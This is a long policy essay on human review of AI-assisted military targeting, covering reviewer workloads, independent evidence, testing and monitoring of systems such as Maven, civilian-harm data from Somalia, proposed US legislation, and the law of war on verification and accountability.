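If 20 reviewers on 12-hour shifts face 1,000 targets in a day, they have about 14 minutes for each. If the software instead produces 1,000 recommendations an hour, the same 20 people have 72 seconds for each. The headquarters would need 240 reviewers on duty at once to restore the 14 minutes.

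Fourteen minutes per target is a maximum, because it leaves no time for meals, handovers or discussion. It is also an average, and reviewers may be rushed when many targets arrive at once. If all 1,000 arrive in the first hour, a team that spends 14 minutes on each will need the whole shift to finish, and commanders may press it to go faster.

Known rates of attack are well below 1,000 an hour. In a sworn declaration quoted by Just Security, the Pentagon's AI chief said a version of xAI's chatbot Grok had contributed to Maven workflows during the Iran war. Those workflows helped send more than 2,000 munitions to 2,000 targets within 96 hours. That is about 500 targets a day, which would give the 20 reviewers almost 29 minutes for each. But reviewers must also examine targets they reject, and the Pentagon does not appear to have said how many people reviewed the targets.

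### Evidence independent of the recommendation

More time helps only if reviewers can find something that contradicts the software. Suppose that the software recommends 1,000 strikes, that 100 of them are wrong, and that reviewers approve all the correct ones. A reviewer who has separate evidence and catches half the errors lets 50 through, which reduces the share of approved strikes that are wrong from 10 per cent without review to about 5 per cent. A reviewer who sees only the software's evidence and catches a tenth of the errors lets 90 through, which reduces the share only to about 9 per cent.

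Adding more reviewers of the second kind would help little. Each misses 90% of errors, so even if their mistakes were unrelated, it would take seven of them in succession to catch half the errors (0.9⁷ ≈ 0.48). Their mistakes would in fact be related, because they would all see the same evidence. Before the Minab strike, people at several stages may have relied on the same outdated database entry.

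The type of error determines how independent a reviewer's evidence must be. Wood and Rebera imagine security staff using software that flags an unarmed person as a threat. A reviewer watches the footage, sees no weapon and prevents a mistake. The reviewer may be using the same footage as the software, but interprets it differently. This works when the software has misread clear footage, but not when the footage itself is misleading. Just Security describes two strikes that killed civilians who had been handling water jugs, one in Kabul in 2021 and the other near the Lebanese border in 2023. Footage of someone loading containers into a car can mislead a person as easily as a machine. The reviewer then needs another kind of source, such as someone who knows where the driver works.

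Beyer's House bill goes further than most towards requiring independent evidence. For five years, commanders or operators would have to verify each target with "a secondary source or data that is not exclusively generated by artificial intelligence". This would stop them from relying on one model to confirm another's output. But people wrote the outdated entry on the Minab school, so that entry might have qualified as a secondary source. A machine-written summary with one sentence added by an analyst might qualify too. The bill also doesn't define an "artificial intelligence-enabled system", which leaves some doubt about whether it covers software that only recommends targets. A stronger rule would require the second source to have a different origin from the first and to be recent enough for the type of target.

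### Competence, refusal and reasons

Reviewers can't tell when the software is wrong unless they can identify targets without it. Kelly's Senate bill would require regular tests of operators' skill in identifying targets manually. The tests' stated purpose is to keep operators effective when the systems fail, but they would also show whether operators can check a system that is working. Reviewers should also know the software's typical mistakes, such as confusing hay balers with launchers. Just Security notes that the bills generally require training without saying how it should address excessive trust in machines.

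A skilled reviewer must also be free to reject targets. Kelly's bill would let operators report concerns about a system's reliability or interface "without fear of reprisal". Another bill, by Senator Adam Schiff, would protect whistleblowers, according to Gizmodo's *Democrats Want a Military AI Restriction Law Following Anthropic’s Pentagon Fallout*. These protections are useful, but a reviewer who rejects a target during routine work is neither reporting a defect nor exposing wrongdoing. The penalty for rejecting targets is also likely to be less obvious than a reprimand. If commanders praise the teams that approve the most targets, careful reviewers will learn that refusing harms their careers.

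Paperwork can have the same effect. In September 2026 Hegseth issued a memo to speed up approval of counter-drone equipment, under which anyone who rejects a request must give a signed explanation that goes to a special task force, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. The rule may be sensible for equipment that troops urgently need, but if an army applied it to targets, reviewers could approve a target with one click and would have to send a memo to a higher office to refuse it. Reviewers should have to give reasons for approvals as well as refusals.

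Kelly's bill would also preserve data on target selection, the system's "decision logic" and the operator's actions. A log of those actions might show only that someone opened a file at 10:02 and approved it at 10:03. In a record of reasons, the reviewer would state which sources they examined, what those sources showed and what doubts remained. Writing this might take a minute, which is a small part of a 14-minute review but most of a 72-second one. If 300 files contain the same pasted sentence, an inspector will have good reason to suspect that nobody reviewed those targets properly.

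### Limits on pace

Just Security notes that the proposed legislation does not address the pace and scale of operations using AI, and that the US military tends to resist limits on either. A limit need not be a fixed number of strikes. A headquarters could set a minimum average time for review and let the number of reviewers determine the pace:

maximum recommendations per hour = 60 × *N* ÷ minimum minutes

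If reviewers must spend at least 15 minutes on each target, 20 of them can review at most 80 targets an hour. A commander who wants 160 must find 20 more qualified people. A minimum review time therefore ties the growth of target lists to the number of reviewers, which neither of the two human-control standards does.

A minimum review time is easy to evade, since a reviewer can open a file and wait without reading it. The same minimum also applies to an isolated radar and an apartment block, unless the headquarters sets different ones. It might be better to let reviewers request each case when they are ready, so that the software cannot build up a queue on their screens. Someone would still have to decide which targets come first, and that ranking would need its own review.

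### A reviewer who has not seen the recommendation

A second reviewer could examine the original images or reports without seeing the software's label, its confidence score or the first reviewer's opinion. This reviewer would answer "What is this building?" rather than "Do you agree that this is a barracks?" If the two reviewers disagreed, the target would stay off the list until someone resolved the disagreement.

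With a fixed staff, adding a second review leaves less time for the first. Suppose one reviewer with 14 minutes catches half the errors. If two reviewers get seven minutes each and their mistakes are unrelated, each must catch at least 29 per cent of the errors to do as well, because 0.71 × 0.71 is about 0.5. If each catches a third, 44 of every 100 errors get through instead of 50. If each catches a fifth, 64 get through. Whether a blind second review is worthwhile therefore depends on how much people miss when they hurry, which an army could measure in exercises.

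The second reviewer would also know that sites are sent for review because someone wants to attack them. A headquarters could mix in ordinary buildings that nobody has nominated, so that "a school" or "a bakery" becomes a normal answer. Adding one ordinary building for every two real nominations would increase the second reviewer's work by 50 per cent. A photograph cannot establish whether a person on a list like Lavender's belongs to an armed group, so the second reviewer would have to read the underlying intelligence without seeing the score.

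### Stricter review for homes, schools and people

Wood and Rebera suggest treating judgement as a finite resource. If so, a headquarters should use more of it where a mistake would do the most harm. The 20 reviewers in the earlier example have 14,400 minutes for 1,000 targets. If 800 are isolated military sites that need five minutes each, reviewers have 52 minutes for each of the other 200, which might be homes, buildings near schools, or individual people.

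A U.S. Senate (2026) bill by Chris Coons and Jack Reed would categorise each AI capability by the level of human judgment needed to reduce risks to life. The categories should also account for the target. The same capability can propose both an airfield and a family's home as targets, so categories based on the system alone would give reviewers little guidance.

Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's bill would send uncertain or unusual outputs for extra human review, according to Just Security. That should catch some errors, but only if commanders act on the doubts it raises. Just Security also cites reports that commanders bypassed warnings about outdated intelligence before the Minab strike. Sorting targets by label would not have helped there, because a target labeled "naval building" would have received the five-minute review. Sorting should therefore use information other than the label, such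 as a current public map. Any building in or beside a town could get the longer review until someone shows it doesn't need one. Many real military buildings would then get the longer review, but most would still be there an hour later.

### Choices people make before a target appears

People also shape the result when they choose training data, set thresholds and decide how much civilian harm to permit. These choices affect far more cases than any single approval. In the earlier launcher detector example, moving from the middle threshold to the low one added about 20 hours of checking. An officer who spends an afternoon deciding whether to lower the threshold may prevent more mistakes than a reviewer does in a week.

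Just Security points out that the bills concentrate on the decision to use force and barely cover earlier steps, such as building the case for a target. Marijan wants operators, commanders and legal advisers to document their decisions throughout a system's life, in a form outsiders can examine. The record for a threshold could include who set it, what error rates that person expected and when someone must review it.

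Early choices can also replace judgements that people should make later. In *Proportionality under Pressure*, Dorsey (2025) warns that numbers such as the non-combatant casualty cut-off value can turn a legal and moral judgement into a calculation. This value is the number of expected civilian casualties above which a strike needs higher-level approval. The law forbids an attack whose expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with its military advantage, and that advantage differs between targets. Five expected civilian deaths might be lawful in an attack on a missile battery but unlawful in an attack on one junior fighter. A cut-off can sensibly determine who must approve a strike, but falling below it doesn't make the strike lawful. The people who set the number also can't foresee later changes, such as a family moving into a targeted warehouse.

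### Whether delay costs lives

The main objection to all these measures is that they take time. Hegseth argues that "the pace of war is changing faster than the process to support it", according to The Korea Times' *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities* (2026). In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?*, the retired general David Deptula doubts that a targeting system designed for counter-insurgency would be useful in a war as fast and large as one against an enemy like China. Delay can also kill people, because a missile launcher that escapes during a review may fire on a barracks or a city an hour later.

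Suppose that a share *e* of recommendations is wrong and reviewers catch a share *c* of those errors. Let *q* be the chance that a real target escapes during the review, *W* the harm from a wrongful strike and *L* the harm from an escape. If reviewers approve every real target, the review reduces total harm when

*e* × *c* × *W* > (1 − *e*) × *q* × *L*

In the example with 100 errors in 1,000, the highest acceptable chance of escape is as follows.

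| Share of errors caught | Wrongful strike as bad as an escape | Wrongful strike three times as bad |
|---|---|---|
| Half | 5.6% | 17% |
| A tenth | 1.1% | 3.3% |

Deptula's objection has little force for fixed buildings, because the chance that one will move during a 14-minute review is close to zero, and an army can review most of them before a war starts. His objection is stronger for mobile targets, such as a launcher that might leave within ten minutes. Several people could then check different sources at the same time, or a drone could follow the launcher while they work. If neither is possible, the commander may reasonably accept a shorter review in open desert but not beside an apartment block. For incoming missiles, there may be no time for review at all, and Beyer's bill exempts missile defence.

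The bill would also make the Pentagon report how much the bill's requirements had prevented or delayed the use of force. This could provide some of the missing evidence about the harm caused by delay. But a count of prevented strikes would include both strikes on real targets and mistaken strikes on schools, so the report should separate the two.

### When review is only a formality

The bottom row of the table shows that supporters of faster targeting have a point about weak review, which delays strikes and catches few errors. Critics of AI targeting also suspect that human review is weak, but for different reasons. An expert interviewed by Responsible Statecraft warned that people who approve targets might be "simply rubber stamping" them and may be unable to understand how the system reached its output. Witnesses at a congressional hearing in September 2026 said that human approval may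 not be enough to ensure control (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

Reported review times in Gaza ranged from seconds to hours, so these warnings don't show that all review is a formality. Planting errors tests review more clearly than counting refusals, because a low refusal rate might only mean that the software is very accurate. If a headquarters adds 20 false targets to an exercise and a reviewer catches only two, the review is almost certainly weak. Someone who normally catches half would do that badly only about once in 5,000 attempts. Planting false targets during real operations would require a reliable block to keep them from reaching a weapon.

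If reviewers fail the test, a headquarters can give them more time or better evidence, or conclude that the software is more reliable than they are. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) cites a philosophical defence of deferring to decision support systems under certain conditions. But a headquarters that routinely defers to the system should treat it as an autonomous weapon and limit its use accordingly, even if someone still presses a button.

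## How errors can be found before and after a system is used

To judge how far to rely on its software, a headquarters needs to know how often the software is wrong in current conditions. Tests before deployment provide some of this information. The rest has to come from exercises with real users and from checking what strikes actually hit.

### Testing the model, the whole system and its use in war

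Engineers test a model by running it on images with known answers and counting the misses and false alarms. A computer can process thousands of images in an hour, but this test measures only the model's own errors. It would not have found the error at Minab, which was in an old database entry.

In a test of the whole system, trained staff review a realistic flow of targets on the screens they will use in war, and testers count how many wrong targets they approve. Testers could plant a ten-year-old "barracks" label on a school and see whether anyone notices. They could also ask staff which errors they expect the software to flag, and compare the answers with what it actually flags. At Central Command, that question might have revealed before the war that some staff expected Maven to warn them about stale intelligence. A display can also cause an accident by itself. Crootof blames a confusing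 navigation interface for the 2017 accident that killed ten sailors on the destroyer USS John S. McCain.

Good results in an exercise don't show how a system will perform in operations, where the enemy adapts and real civilians come and go. Assaad and Dorsey (2025), in *Designing Lawful Military AI*, argue that it is almost impossible to build a dataset that captures every aspect of a battlefield, and that simulations cannot fully replicate one. Crootof describes a test by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, in which eight Marines fooled a detector that had been trained to recognise Marines, presumably from data that showed them walking. A few turned somersaults, one pretended to be a fir tree, and others hid beneath a cardboard box.

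Commanders can also misuse a well-designed system. Assaad and Dorsey think that Lavender and the Gospel could in principle have passed a formal legal review, because the problems came more from how the army used them than from their design.

### How many trials a claim needs

Suppose a system makes an error in a share *p* of cases. The chance that it gets through *n* independent trials without one is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A tester who sees no errors can rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, any value of *p* for which that chance is below 5 per cent. The limit is where

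(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

Showing that the error rate is below 1 per cent takes about 300 trials without an error, and showing that it is below 0.1 per cent takes about 3,000. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Each error during the test raises the number of trials needed.

| Errors seen | Trials to show a rate below 1% | Trials to show a rate below 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
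| 0 | 300 | 3,000 |
| 1 | 470 | 4,700 |
| 2 | 630 | 6,300 |

Even an error rate of 1 per cent may be too high. Klare reports roughly 13,000 targets for the first 38 days of the Iran war. At that rate, about 130 of them would be wrong, and at 0.1 per cent, about 13 would be. A system that passed 300 trials without an error could still have either rate.

The trials also have to be independent. A test that uses 300 video frames of only ten trucks is closer to ten trials than to 300, and ten trials without an error can't rule out an error rate of 25 per cent. An overall result does not cover every condition. If 270 of 300 trials took place in open desert and 30 in towns, the upper limit on the error rate in towns is about 10 per cent, and towns are where an error is most likely to kill civilians.

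A model can process 3,000 images in an afternoon. A team that needs 15 minutes to review each target would take 750 hours, or more than 60 twelve-hour shifts, to review 3,000. Armies will therefore usually have much stronger evidence about the model than about people and software working together, and they should not quote figures for the model alone as if they described the combination.

### Why updates and new theatres weaken the evidence

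Test results apply only to the version of a system that was tested. When companies retrained Maven's models overnight for Ukraine, they changed the numbers inside the models, which could improve detection in snow and make it worse somewhere else. Engineers can rerun the old test on the new version, but if they do this many times and keep whichever version scores best, they gradually fit the model to the test, so they also need some test cases that nobody has used before.

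Comparing the two versions saves work. If their outputs differ on only 40 of 10,000 stored images, a person can examine those 40 and see which version was right. But this does not reveal errors that both versions make, or show how the new one handles scenes that are not among the stored images. Finding out whether users behave differently with the new version would require another exercise.

Moving a system to a new theatre causes a distribution shift, so 3,000 error-free trials in a desert are weak evidence of how it will perform in a jungle. A small local test can quickly expose a severe failure, though it can't show that the system is safe. If the error rate has risen to 30 per cent, the chance of seeing no errors in 20 trials is less than one in 1,000. A unit could run those 20 trials on its first day in the new theatre.

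The purpose of a system can change too. Assaad and Dorsey point out that Maven began as a tool for analysing video and that operators turned it into a targeting tool by experimenting with it. An error rate that is tolerable when an analyst is deciding which footage to watch may be far too high when the same detection is used to start a target file. Assaad and Dorsey conclude that one review before deployment is no longer enough and that armies may need to repeat it.

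### Monitoring a system in use

The most direct way to check a live system is to send it cases with known answers. Suppose a headquarters adds 50 images of launchers to the stream each day and the model normally finds 45. If it finds only 30 one day, the drop is very unlikely to be due to chance. Some of the images should be new pictures of the army's own vehicles, parked in the area where it is fighting, because old pictures will not show the effect of current conditions such as fresh snow. Every planted case should carry a hidden tag that stops it from reaching weapons.

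Software can also warn users about unfamiliar data, even when the right answers aren't available. It measures how much each new image differs from the training images, for instance in brightness, texture or the model's internal measurements. Engineers might set the alert so that 1 per cent of ordinary images trigger it. If 40 per cent trigger it after a snowfall, the unit should distrust the confidence scores until someone has tested the model again. These alerts will sometimes go off over harmless changes, such as a new camera setting, and will miss errors in data that looks normal. The Marine who imitated a fir tree may well have looked like ordinary background, and an outdated but correctly formatted database entry would also look normal.

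Auditors who examine only the recommendations that reviewers accepted can estimate how many approved targets were wrong, but not how many real launchers the reviewers rejected or the model missed. They should therefore also check random samples of rejected recommendations and of images in which the model found nothing. If five of 500 such images contain a launcher, then about 100 in every 10,000 probably do, though the sample is consistent with anything from about 30 to 230.

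Auditors should not know what the first reviewer decided. Their findings also matter for training, because engineers may use reviewers' decisions as labels for the next version of the model. If reviewers approved a hay baler as a launcher and nobody corrected the file, the model will learn to label hay balers as launchers.

### Records that can recreate the screen

An investigator needs to know what the commander saw. A useful log would store the model's version, its threshold, each source and its date, and an image of the display at the moment of approval. The image is needed because the software may have shown the sources differently from how they were stored, or hidden them behind a click.

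Crootof writes that the USS Vincennes's Aegis system mislabelled an airliner with the icon of an Iranian fighter, whereas Kahn and colleagues say the system identified it correctly. Both could be partly right if the underlying data were correct but the symbol on the screen was wrong. The lesson for designers depends on whether the data or the display failed.

A command cannot learn from software's mistakes if it has no usable record of whether the software helped to choose a target, as American strikes in Iraq and Syria in February 2024 show. That month Schuyler Moore, then Central Command's chief technology officer, said that Project Maven's algorithms had helped to identify the more than 85 targets hit, according to Airwars. A joint investigation with Airwars, reported in The Independent's *‘We want to use it for everything’* (2026), found that the strikes killed a 20-year-old student,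 Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi. Central Command later said that it "did not know" whether AI had been involved. In late 2024 the military accepted that two civilian deaths were "more likely than not", according to Newswav's *AI, a dead student, and US airstrikes*.

Assaad and Dorsey want systems that outsiders can audit at each stage, from developing and validating a target to the attack and the assessment afterwards. Armed forces will object that the audit logs would be valuable to an enemy. That risk justifies restricting access, but investigators with security clearance could still use the logs.

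### Comparing strikes with evidence from the ground

After a strike, analysts usually assess the damage from drone or satellite images. The images can show that the bomb hit the intended building, but seldom whether the building was a lawful target. If the building's file wrongly lists it as a barracks, the analysts will record its destruction as a success. Software that uses their reports to draw up the next list of targets will treat the wrong label as confirmed.

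The same camera can still reveal errors if it records something that the original judgement did not rely on. Suppose that 60 per cent of real rocket depots explode a second time when hit, and ordinary warehouses almost never do. If an army bombs 100 supposed depots and sees only 20 second explosions, probably only about 33 were depots. Analysts would know that the method of selecting targets had failed, although they couldn't tell which of the other 80 sites were mistakes.

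For a single strike, people on the ground often have the best evidence. In April 2018 an American strike in Somalia killed a woman and a child. The Intercept (2019) reported that US Africa Command first concluded it had killed no civilians, then admitted the deaths a year later. The Pentagon's inquiry, which The Intercept (2023) published, found that the operators had followed standard procedures. An audit that checked only whether staff followed the rules would therefore have found no fault.

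Outside evidence sometimes changes the official count of civilian deaths. In August 2026 a Pentagon report accepted that two strikes in Yemen in 2025 had killed more than 140 civilians, after Airwars had documented the campaign strike by strike (Airwars, *The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes*, 2026). The United States has not accepted that any civilian died in an American strike on the Somali town of Jamaame, although The Guardian (2026) used photographs, video and X-rays to conclude that the strike killed at least 12 civilians, including eight children. The Guardian does not suggest that AI chose the target.

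Such checks are becoming harder. US Africa Command stopped publishing casualty estimates in spring 2025, according to IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump Quietly Oversees Record-Breaking 58 Bombing Strikes In Somalia* (2026). The command had carried out at least 104 strikes in Somalia in 2026 by the end of November, according to DeCamp's *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year* (2026).

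### Strikes in Somalia before and after Maven

The first attempt to measure Maven's effect on civilians also comes from Somalia. In November 2026 Shabibi compared the two years before Maven arrived there, in December 2017, with the two years after. The study uses records from Airwars, which collects military statements, news reports, photographs, videos, social media posts and internal documents obtained by journalists (The Intercept, 2020). The figures below come from Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), except for the deaths per strike, which are calculated from those figures.

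| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes attributed to US forces | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, minimum | 25 | 79 |
| Civilians killed per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Most of the increase in civilian deaths came from the larger number of strikes. If the average number of civilians killed per strike had stayed the same, 153 strikes would have killed about 60. The extra strikes account for about 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the higher average per strike accounts for the other 19.

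The change in the share of harmful strikes, from one in seven (about nine of 64) to one in five (about 31 of 153), is weaker evidence than it looks. If the underlying risk had stayed the same, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about one time in four. The rise in the number of strikes is too large for chance to explain.

Even that rise may have had little to do with Maven. The Intercept reported in 2019 that President Trump had designated parts of Somalia as areas of active hostilities in March 2017. This lifted Obama-era rules that required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilian would be harmed. The administration also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and the military made more use of private contractors. Shabibi acknowledges these other causes. The rules were loosened about nine months before Maven arrived, so the "before"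 period combines strict and loose rules. Splitting that period at March 2017 would show whether harm rose with the new rules or only after the software came, although each part would contain few strikes.

The data have limits too. *Appendix A* (2023), part of a paper from the Promise Institute at UCLA, counted 329 likely American strikes on al-Shabaab and al-Qaeda in Airwars' Somalia records. The US command had claimed 245 of them. According to an analysis on the Somali news site Hiiraan Online, broad criteria for attributing strikes capture covert American ones that officials have passed off as someone else's, but can also wrongly attribute other forces' strikes to the United States.

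The study also seems to count more deaths than Airwars considers well supported. An archived Airwars page, *US Forces in Somalia*, gives 91 to 167 civilian deaths for the campaign since 2007, counting only reports that Airwars graded as fair or that US forces had confirmed. The study's two minimums add up to 104 in four years. Either Airwars has since revised its records, or the study includes allegations with weaker support. US forces had confirmed only five civilian deaths since 2007, which is a reason to use outside records despite their faults.

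The Pentagon keeps information about which strikes used Maven classified. With that information, researchers could compare strikes by the same command, under the same rules, with and without the software. They can't easily use another war as a control, because Maven reached Iraq and Syria in the same month. For now, the study is good evidence that civilian deaths rose after Maven arrived, but it can't show that Maven caused any of them.

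### The evidence that accuracy has improved

A study of more than 2,000 incidents found that misidentification caused half of all civilian-harm incidents in Afghanistan, according to Crootof. Software that identified people and buildings better could therefore prevent a great deal of harm, which is a serious argument for using it. The same research found that as special forces harmed civilians less often, more of their missions succeeded, so protecting civilians doesn't have to make missions less effective.

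But this shows only what better identification could achieve, not what Maven has achieved. When asked about the Somalia study, Palantir said its technology was critical to protecting civilians, but Bot Mutiny's account of the reply contains no error rates. CSIS also credits the system with improving, but gives no error rates either.

More strikes could also cancel such a gain. If misidentifications caused half of all incidents and software prevented a third of misidentifications, incidents would fall by a sixth, but a 20 per cent rise in strikes would offset that fall. In Somalia, strikes rose by almost 140 per cent.

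The claims that accuracy has improved and that harm has increased therefore both rest on incomplete evidence, but the evidence on accuracy would be easier to complete. The Pentagon has the test results, the strike files and the record of which units had the software, while outside researchers can only count deaths and infer the rest. The Pentagon could publish error rates without revealing how the models work.

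### The test office and a system for reporting incidents

Congress created the Pentagon's Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983 so that someone other than the officials who buy weapons would judge whether the weapons work in realistic conditions. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office to shrink to 30 civilians, 15 service members and one senior leader, about half its previous size. He argued that it duplicated work done elsewhere and slowed the delivery of weapons.

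The armed services have their own testers, and slow testing can leave troops without a useful tool. But a service that has promised to field a system by a certain date has a reason to prefer a quick and favourable result. Reducing the independent office also makes it harder to repeat whole-system tests after each update, because those tests require staff and time, while companies can rerun model tests themselves. Assaad and Dorsey say that developers have often sidelined thorough testing of military AI to move faster. They accept that older testing methods need to change for AI but reject the claim that these methods no longer work.

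Congress has moved the other way in some respects. The defence act for 2026 requires the Pentagon to develop a standard framework for assessing the AI models it uses, according to the Institute for Law & AI. The House's defence bill for 2027 would add a programme to report, track, analyse and fix AI incidents and vulnerabilities that arise during development, testing, procurement or operation, MeriTalk reported in May 2026. The law firm Wiley's *New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed for DOD* (2026) calls the programme the first of its kind and notes that it would include protected disclosures, but says other details are vague.

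A useful definition of an incident would include mistakes that software repeated or made harder to notice. A definition limited to faults in a model might exclude Minab, because Maven passed on a human error. Near misses should also count, such as a school that a reviewer removed from a target list an hour before a strike. They are more common than disasters, so they reveal weaknesses sooner, but people will report them only if doing so is safe.

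The same bill would create a framework for getting new models into use faster. This can work alongside reporting if reports on one version delay or change the next. Otherwise, new versions may arrive before anyone has finished analysing what went wrong with the old ones.

The House passed the bill on 22 July 2026. Gungor and Guldogan (2026), in *US House passes defense authorization bill*, give the vote as 216 to 212, and their breakdown by party matches the figure of 216. MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate* gives it as 219 to 206. A motion to begin debate on the Senate's version had failed on 14 July. By mid-November Congress still had to negotiate and pass a final text, according to The Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026). Defense Daily's *Kaine* reported that Senator Tim Kaine expected the bill to be resolved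 together with the Pentagon's budget. The deadline for government funding was 11 December. If the current Congress ends without passing the bill, the next one, in which Democrats will control both chambers, would have to reintroduce the reporting programme.

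## Who answers when the picture was wrong

An investigation can establish why a strike hit the wrong building without settling who has to answer for it. Accountability depends on what the law required of the people involved and what they knew at the time.

### The legal tests

Most of the rules are in Additional Protocol I of 1977, a treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. More than 170 states have joined it. The United States, Israel and Iran have not, but the central targeting rules also bind them as customary law, which comes from what states consistently do and accept as legally required.

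| Rule | Articles | What the text requires |
|---|---|---|
| Distinction | 48, 52 | Attack only fighters and military objectives, meaning objects that make "an effective contribution to military action" and whose destruction offers "a definite military advantage" |
| Presumption of civilian status | 50, 52 | "In case of doubt", treat a person as a civilian, and presume that a house or school is not in military use |
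| Proportionality | 51, 57 | Do not attack if the expected civilian harm would be "excessive" compared with the "concrete and direct military advantage anticipated" |
| Precautions in attack | 57 | Do "everything feasible to verify" the target, choose weapons and methods that spare civilians, and call off the attack if the target turns out not to be military |

The treaty does not quantify "doubt" or "feasible". When Britain joined, it declared that the presumption applies only if substantial doubt remains after an assessment, and that "feasible" means practicable given all the circumstances, including military ones. The Pentagon long denied that customary law contained such a presumption, but since 2023 it has told commanders in its Law of War Manual to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates otherwise.

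The treaty names schools, but the presumption protects them only if somebody has a doubt. In the Minab strike, reviewers had a record that placed the building inside a naval base, and they reportedly stayed confident in it throughout. Software that displays an old label as a firm fact can remove doubt, which makes the duty to verify more important, because that duty applies even when commanders are confident.

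Courts judge commanders on the information available at the time. In 1948 an American tribunal at Nuremberg acquitted the German general Lothar Rendulic of one charge, the needless devastation of northern Norway, because he had honestly but wrongly believed that Soviet troops were close behind him. Later courts have also asked whether the commander's judgment was reasonable. When the Yugoslavia tribunal tried Stanislav Galić, who commanded Bosnian Serb forces around Sarajevo, it asked what a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's place would have expected, "making reasonable use of the information available to him or her". Lawyers call this the reasonable commander test.

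### When relying on a machine is reasonable

An officer who acts on an informant's tip should know whether the informant has been right before. By the same reasoning, an officer who acts on a model's output should know how reliable the model has been, although the Protocol doesn't single out software or mention error rates.

The launcher detector described earlier was 98 per cent accurate, but only 18 per cent of its alarms were correct. A commander who knew the second figure could not reasonably strike on an alarm alone, but one who had heard only the first might think she could. Whether she acted reasonably then depends on how hard it would have been to find out the second figure. If the test results were on file at her headquarters, asking for them would have taken minutes, and "everything feasible" surely includes that. If nobody had ever measured the error rate, she should have treated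 the alarm as a lead of unknown reliability.

A commander should know whether anyone has tested a tool in conditions like hers and roughly how well it did, though she need not memorise every tool's error rate. A ship's captain with 30 seconds to decide can't look this up, so the duty falls mainly on whoever put the system on the ship. A committee that advised the Yugoslavia tribunal's prosecutor on NATO's 1999 bombing campaign took a similar view, writing that commanders must set up an effective system for collecting and evaluating information about targets.

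Knowing the error rate creates a harder problem. Suppose a general approves attacks on 1,000 people from a list that he knows is 90 per cent right. Some lawyers might accept a one-in-ten doubt about each person, but the general can be practically certain that about 100 of the 1,000 are not lawful targets, although he doesn't know which. The targeting rules apply to one attack at a time, and no international court appears to have decided whether knowing this about a whole list makes him guilty. The safest answer is that he may use the list to decide whom to investigate but not whom to attack.

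### Whether decision support needs a weapons review

Some of this checking should happen before a commander sees the system. Under Article 36 of the Protocol, any state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts "a new weapon, means or method of warfare" must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Reviewers can then reject the system or attach conditions. *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review* (Buchan, 2026) suggests that conditions for AI could include limiting use to stable, predictable settings or requiring direct human control.

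The duty is weak in practice. Buchan cites a 2019 estimate that fewer than 20 countries were known to conduct reviews, and most keep the results secret. The United States conducts them as a matter of policy but denies that Article 36 reflects customary law.

The Protocol doesn't define "weapon", "means" or "method", so lawyers disagree about whether decision support systems need a review. Buchan defines a means of warfare as equipment that is not itself a weapon but directly affects a force's ability to attack. By that definition, Lavender and the Gospel need a review even though people make the final decision, while software for mapping terrain does not. Klonowska's *Article 36* (2020) reaches a similar result by treating decision support as at least a method of warfare. The category has also widened before. It now includes mine-clearance vehicles and some cyber tools, according to an article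 on the blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross, ICRC (2022).

The American position is narrower because the Pentagon reviews only weapons and weapon systems. Under the usual test, a sensor or program belongs to a weapon system only if it is an integral part of the weapon. Buchan thinks Israel's Iron Dome passes this test as a whole, because nothing interrupts the chain from detecting a rocket to intercepting it. With the Maven Smart System, the chain stops at a person, so the Pentagon could argue that the system needs no review.

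One practical reason for the narrow reading is that a wide one might require lawyers to review every database. But Buchan's distinction is hard to apply to Maven, where one map shows both the terrain and proposed targets. Reviewing individual functions would be simpler. Those that label, rank or propose targets would need a review, and the budgeting tool would not.

Buchan and Australia also differ on when updates require a new review. Buchan would require one only after a material change, such as modifying a defensive cyber tool to attack. Australia plans to review autonomous weapons throughout their service. When companies retrained Maven's models overnight for Ukraine, the software's error rate could have changed a great deal, but Buchan's test would probably not have required a review because the software's job stayed the same. The Australian approach suits such software better, provided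 reviewers can examine only what has changed.

Buchan also warns that if nobody can explain why a model passed its tests, its success "may be more luck than judgement". The warning seems too strong for a large test in realistic conditions, which is good evidence even without an explanation. The lack of an explanation matters most when conditions change, because nobody can then tell which results still hold.

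A review can't prevent misuse. Assaad and Dorsey think Lavender could have passed one. But Buchan argues that reviews should also tell commanders how they may lawfully use a system. If reviewers also told commanders the conditions a system was tested under and its error rates, commanders could judge whether relying on it is reasonable.

### Three kinds of responsibility

After an unlawful strike, three bodies of law may apply, and each requires a different state of mind.

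| Kind | Who answers | State of mind required |
|---|---|---|
| State responsibility | The state whose forces attacked | Generally none |
| Command responsibility | A superior who failed to prevent or punish subordinates' crimes | Knew, or should have known, about the crimes |
| Individual guilt for a war crime | The person who committed or ordered the attack | Intent or knowledge, though some courts accept recklessness |

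State responsibility is the broadest kind, because a state answers for everything its armed forces do and may owe compensation. But some lawyers think that hitting civilians through an honest and reasonable mistake breaks no rule. If they are right, the state owes nothing for such a mistake.

Command responsibility makes a superior answerable only for crimes committed by subordinates. An analyst's honest mistake is not a crime, and software can't commit one. The "should have known" standard comes from the Rome Statute, the treaty that founded the International Criminal Court. The Protocol's test is instead whether the superior had information that should have led them to conclude that a subordinate was committing or going to commit a crime.

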